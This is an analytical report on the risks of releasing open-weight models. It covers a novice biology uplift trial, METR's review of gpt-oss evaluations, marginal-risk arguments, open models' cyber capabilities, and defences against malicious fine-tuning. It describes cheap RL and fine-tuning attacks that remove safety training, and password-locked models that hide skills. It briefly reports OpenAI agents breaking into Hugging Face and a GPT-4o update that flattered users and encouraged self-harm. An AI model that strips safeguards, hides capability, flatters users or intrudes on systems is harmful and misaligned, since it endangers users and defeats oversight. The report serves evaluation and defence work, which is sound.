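*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this directly from June to August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together stood in for a larger project with possible dangerous uses. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, and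 76 to use the web without AI models. The models' safety classifiers were turned off.

Four people in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the group without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main outcome. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

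The interval is so wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% they saw in the group without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in a standard two-sided test, they would have needed about 320 people in each group.

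Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher success rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, because they added it after seeing how few people had completed the individual tasks.

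Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and SecureBio's virology test, both of which OpenAI used to test gpt-oss. The models' high scores did not lead to a large, clear rise in completed laboratory work. One possible reason is that novices can't recognise a wrong answer. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong materials, and participants who used models requested the right ones about as often as those who didn't.

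The same problem could limit gpt-oss. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b, without a browser, answered 17% of the about 4,000 factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 78% incorrectly. An expert might catch many such errors, and a browser should reduce them, but a novice relying on the model's memory could waste weeks on one.

Hong and colleagues caution that their trial's results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. Nobody had retrained the models for the tasks, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. About 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. Newer models and more experienced users might do better. But real projects are harder in some ways, because the trial provided an equipped laboratory and didn't require participants to obtain materials.

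The trial also shows that experts can misjudge which steps are hard. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models managed it. Other tasks were much harder than expected. OpenAI's biology tests depend on the same kind of judgement, so they could make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

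### METR's review

METR published its review of the gpt-oss experiments in October 2025. It could recommend only changes that fitted OpenAI's 14-day limit, and it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. A non-disclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing the review. METR says it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

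METR read that draft, details of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, the model OpenAI had used for preliminary experiments. It then made 17 recommendations, six of them high-urgency. The table gives METR's own count of those OpenAI adopted.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Of which high-urgency | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 1 | 2 |
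| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 6 | 8 |

METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the experts. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so a wrong score on ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI classed a model as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added the training data on planted protocol errors after METR asked for data closer to ProtocolQA.

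OpenAI adopted three other high-urgency recommendations, which were to show how scores change with more test-time compute, to state its assumptions about attackers, and to separate refusals from lack of skill. METR considers five of the six implemented and the sixth, clear criteria for High capability, only partly addressed.

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8. The difference may be the partly addressed item, which OpenAI lists as implemented. In the model card, OpenAI gives no separate total for METR but reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as high-urgency.

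The missing criteria matter more than the count. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. It also described its decision as holistic and based on threat models and safeguards as well as scores.

Without knowing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how large an error in the estimate would change the conclusion. If a model had to match the experts on ProtocolQA to count as High, the retrained gpt-oss would need to nearly double its score of about 28%, so an underestimate of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion, but with a lower threshold the same error could.

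### Checks that would strengthen an estimate

An evaluator should report how much effort went into elicitation and compare it with what the attacker's resources would allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy of extrapolating from its own elicitation resources to those of the relevant attackers. It rates the developer's justification at 75% and recommends more detail on the attackers' assumed resources and the compute used for fine-tuning.

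With those figures, an evaluator could add a safety margin. Suppose a model scores 28%, the last doubling of training compute added three points, and the attacker could afford four more doublings. If each one also added three points, the model would score 40%. The evaluator could then compare 40%, rather than 28%, with the threshold. This margin accounts for more training with the same recipe, but not for a better recipe or better data.

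An evaluator could test the training method by running it on a model with a known hidden skill, such as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. If the method recovers only half of the hidden performance, a low score on the real model is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, since a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than one that wasn't hidden on purpose.

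A second team could also try to beat the first team's score with its own data and methods. If it succeeds easily, the first estimate was too low. Casper and colleagues argue that studying open-weight risks requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. But to avoid helping attackers, Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level description of their training, so a second team might need to see the details in confidence, as METR did.

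Retraining at least the strongest rival model in the same way as the new model would be the most useful addition to an estimate of marginal risk. This takes more compute, but the evaluator already has the training tasks and graders.

The developer should also set its thresholds before it sees the results. METR prefers published thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next. Since new tests can make that difficult, it suggests as a compromise that the developer regularly update the thresholds and share them with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

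Finally, a supervised laboratory trial could give novices harmless tasks and compare those who use the retrained model with those who use the best model already available. Scoring each step as well as the finished work, as Hong and colleagues did, would make the trial more likely to detect a difference when few people finish.

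## How the estimate is used in decisions to release a model

After estimating how dangerous a model could become if retrained, a developer must decide whether to release it. The developer sets a capability threshold, chooses tests that indicate whether a model has reached it, and runs them on the most capable version it can make. It then considers the results alongside the safeguards it could put in place.

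For gpt-oss, OpenAI's main indicator in biology was a comparison with o3. The retrained model did no better than o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so it concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. METR pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose which scores would have changed this conclusion.

A gpt-oss score just under o3's was reassuring only if OpenAI had been right to place o3 below the High threshold. Because o3 was close to that threshold, there was a real risk that OpenAI had misclassified it.

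### Why the same score can lead to different decisions

A developer can still release a closed model that reaches High. OpenAI treats GPT-5.2-Codex, a closed programming model, as High in biology and deploys it with the safeguards it uses for other GPT-5 models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

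Safeguards like these offer little protection for an open-weight model, so a score that would lead a developer to add safeguards to a closed model could be a reason not to release an open-weight one.

An underestimate also does more harm when the weights are public, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to it after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at over 3 million a month.

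Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. That year's frameworks differed in how they treated modified models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to testing models without the safety training that can hide a capability, and to considering what a realistic attacker could add by fine-tuning. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse fewer requests, a much smaller effort than a seven-figure RL run. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a looser commitment to test models with suitable scaffolding and other additions. Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so its classification depended partly on what other tools could already do.

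### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI considered both the absolute and the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses in an attacker's hands, regardless of what else the attacker could use, while marginal risk is only the danger the release adds beyond those alternatives.

The argument for looking at marginal risk is that attackers can already use the best open model. Suppose that model scores 38 on a test of some dangerous skill, and a developer has a new one that scores 40. Withholding the new model denies attackers two points of capability, but everyone else also loses whatever it does better.

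The objection is that many small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose experts agree that a score of 50 is too dangerous, and the best open model scores 30. Each developer follows the rule that a new model may score at most three points above the best open model available. The next releases score 33, 36, 39, 42, 45, 48 and 51. The seventh crosses the threshold, although no developer has broken the rule. If a new record comes every two months, reaching 51 takes 14 months.

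Noise makes the problem worse. Three points is well within the margin of error of a test like ProtocolQA, so each step could look like no change.

The same increase in score can also add more danger at some levels than at others. Suppose an attack has ten stages and fails if the model fails any of them. Raising the success rate per stage from 80% to 83% raises the chance of completing the attack from 11% to 16%. Raising it from 92% to 95% raises that chance from 43% to 60%. A rule that always allows a three-point increase would therefore allow larger increases in danger as models improve.

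One reply is that a single developer can't stop the series. If a competitor would release an equally capable model two months later, withholding this one delays attackers by only two months. The delay may still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix flaws.

A developer can also apply an absolute threshold alongside the marginal test, as OpenAI did. In the example, the threshold would block the seventh release. But it works only if every developer capable of building that model applies a similar one. Once one developer releases a model that scores 51, the next can argue that another model with the same score adds no risk.

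A developer deciding on one release has good reason to consider marginal risk, because the marginal argument is right about each release. But the objection is right about the whole series of releases, so a regulator who can bind all the developers should pay more attention to the total risk.

### The benefits claimed for open weights

Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and keep using it even if the developer loses interest. Outside researchers can study it directly. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

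The economic benefits are harder to measure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tying a model's openness to how safe it has proved. It acknowledges that few studies cover advanced open-weight models, so it relies on related research, including an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs. That figure is weak evidence about AI models because they cost far more to run than most software.

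When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, closed models refused to help with the investigation because their safeguards mistook it for an attack. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A model that doesn't refuse such requests would also be useful to an attacker.

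In a July 2026 letter described in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

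A new open model that is hardly more useful to attackers than the last one may also be hardly more useful to defenders. The case for release is strongest when the model is better than the last one at ordinary work but no better at dangerous tasks, so a developer should measure both.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Marginal risk depends on what attackers can already download, and that changed quickly in 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute compared leading open and closed models on security tasks. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

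The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks. One of these, a corporate network called The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks.

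CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's security skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones, but many cheap attempts can partly make up for a lower success rate when the target can be reset.

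AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in security skill that AISI had seen. If the lag held, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether this will happen.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had not reached that level in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it got to step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On *ExploitBench*, it gained full control of the target program in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

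### What more training did to GLM-5.2

AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' skills and says it therefore probably underestimated them slightly. Z.ai's next release suggests the underestimate could be large. GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from further training after the initial stage. The table gives the card's results on three security benchmarks.

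| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 within six hours | 39 | 130 |
| ExploitBench, average share of graded checks passed | 24.4% | 54.4% |

In about two months, the ExploitBench score more than doubled. The two best closed models in the comparison scored 78.0% and 76.5%.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company credits more RL and synthetic training environments. Z.ai calls the new security skills "emergent" and says that they developed faster than it expected. But Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise on security tasks.

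This is a far larger gain than OpenAI got from training gpt-oss on security challenges. It fits the earlier suggestion that a model better at long tasks would gain more from RL. GLM-5.3 also improved a lot at programming, so part of the gain may come from general skill.

The result doesn't estimate what an outside attacker could do on a fixed budget, because the card doesn't give the cost of the training and Z.ai has data, software and staff that few attackers could match. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score also comes from Z.ai's own test. Even so, a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have shown less than half of the ExploitBench score that its base model could reach.

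### Biology and refusals

The evidence in biology is less detailed. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says her team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. But she stresses that information is only one small step towards an attack, which would also require materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent. In August 2026, she told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

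SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 in biology and security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the security benchmark with it. The refusals are good evidence about Opus's safeguards, but they make it hard to tell how far GLM-5.2 trails Opus in security skill.

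### What developers test before release

Few developers of open-weight models evaluate them with this kind of misuse in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing such models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

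The review ended too early to cover GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Glimmer. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 includes no safety tests, and therefore none on a version trained further for misuse. The UK and US institutes report no such training in their assessment of Kimi K3 either. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive security work, so refusals probably didn't hide much of its skill. However, their scores don't show how much skill further RL would add.

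Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because the developer can still change its plans. Two weeks is a short time for such tests, though, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

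### Raising the attacker's price

A developer can also try to make a model harder to retrain. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make retraining more expensive. Filtering the pre-training data does this by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, while most other defences try to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

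Researchers usually measure such a defence by how many training steps it survives. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that ordinary refusal training fails within a few steps, while a method called TAR withstands hundreds. Even so, 500 steps would cost only $2.50 at the estimated cost per step of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

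Resistance can also depend heavily on the attacker's data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which trains a model to stay safe under simulated attacks. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights and an attacker who could change all of them by supervised fine-tuning. After an attack with one dataset, the model trained with PATCHER complied with 18% of harmful requests on a standard benchmark, compared with 56% for a model given ordinary fine-tuning instead. With another dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%. The paper's headline reduction of 67.5% comes from the first dataset. In these tests, models defended with TAR did worse than those given ordinary fine-tuning, complying with at least 91% of harmful requests.

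*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) examines harmful RL on a commercial training service, where the customer supplies the tasks and the grader. It reports that an attack costing as little as $20 can remove a model's safety training. On gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, the average harmfulness score across three benchmarks rose from about 2 to 67.

Their defence checks whether the customer's grader gives harmful answers higher scores. If so, the service reverses the reward so that training discourages those answers. In their tests, this greatly reduced the harm and still let customers train the model for ordinary tasks. An attacker who knew about the defence could evade detection more often, but not reliably.

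This check could help a developer that keeps its weights private and sells fine-tuning. It doesn't protect downloaded weights, because the attacker runs the training software and can leave the check out. Huang and colleagues also tested whether RL could make a model comply with harmful requests, not whether it could make the model more skilled. Someone who trains a model on ordinary security exercises may never use a grader that favours openly harmful answers.

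A high attack cost may do little to protect an open-weight model, because one person can pay it and share the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If breaking a defence cost $100,000, most attackers could not afford it, but they could use a modified copy once somebody had uploaded one.
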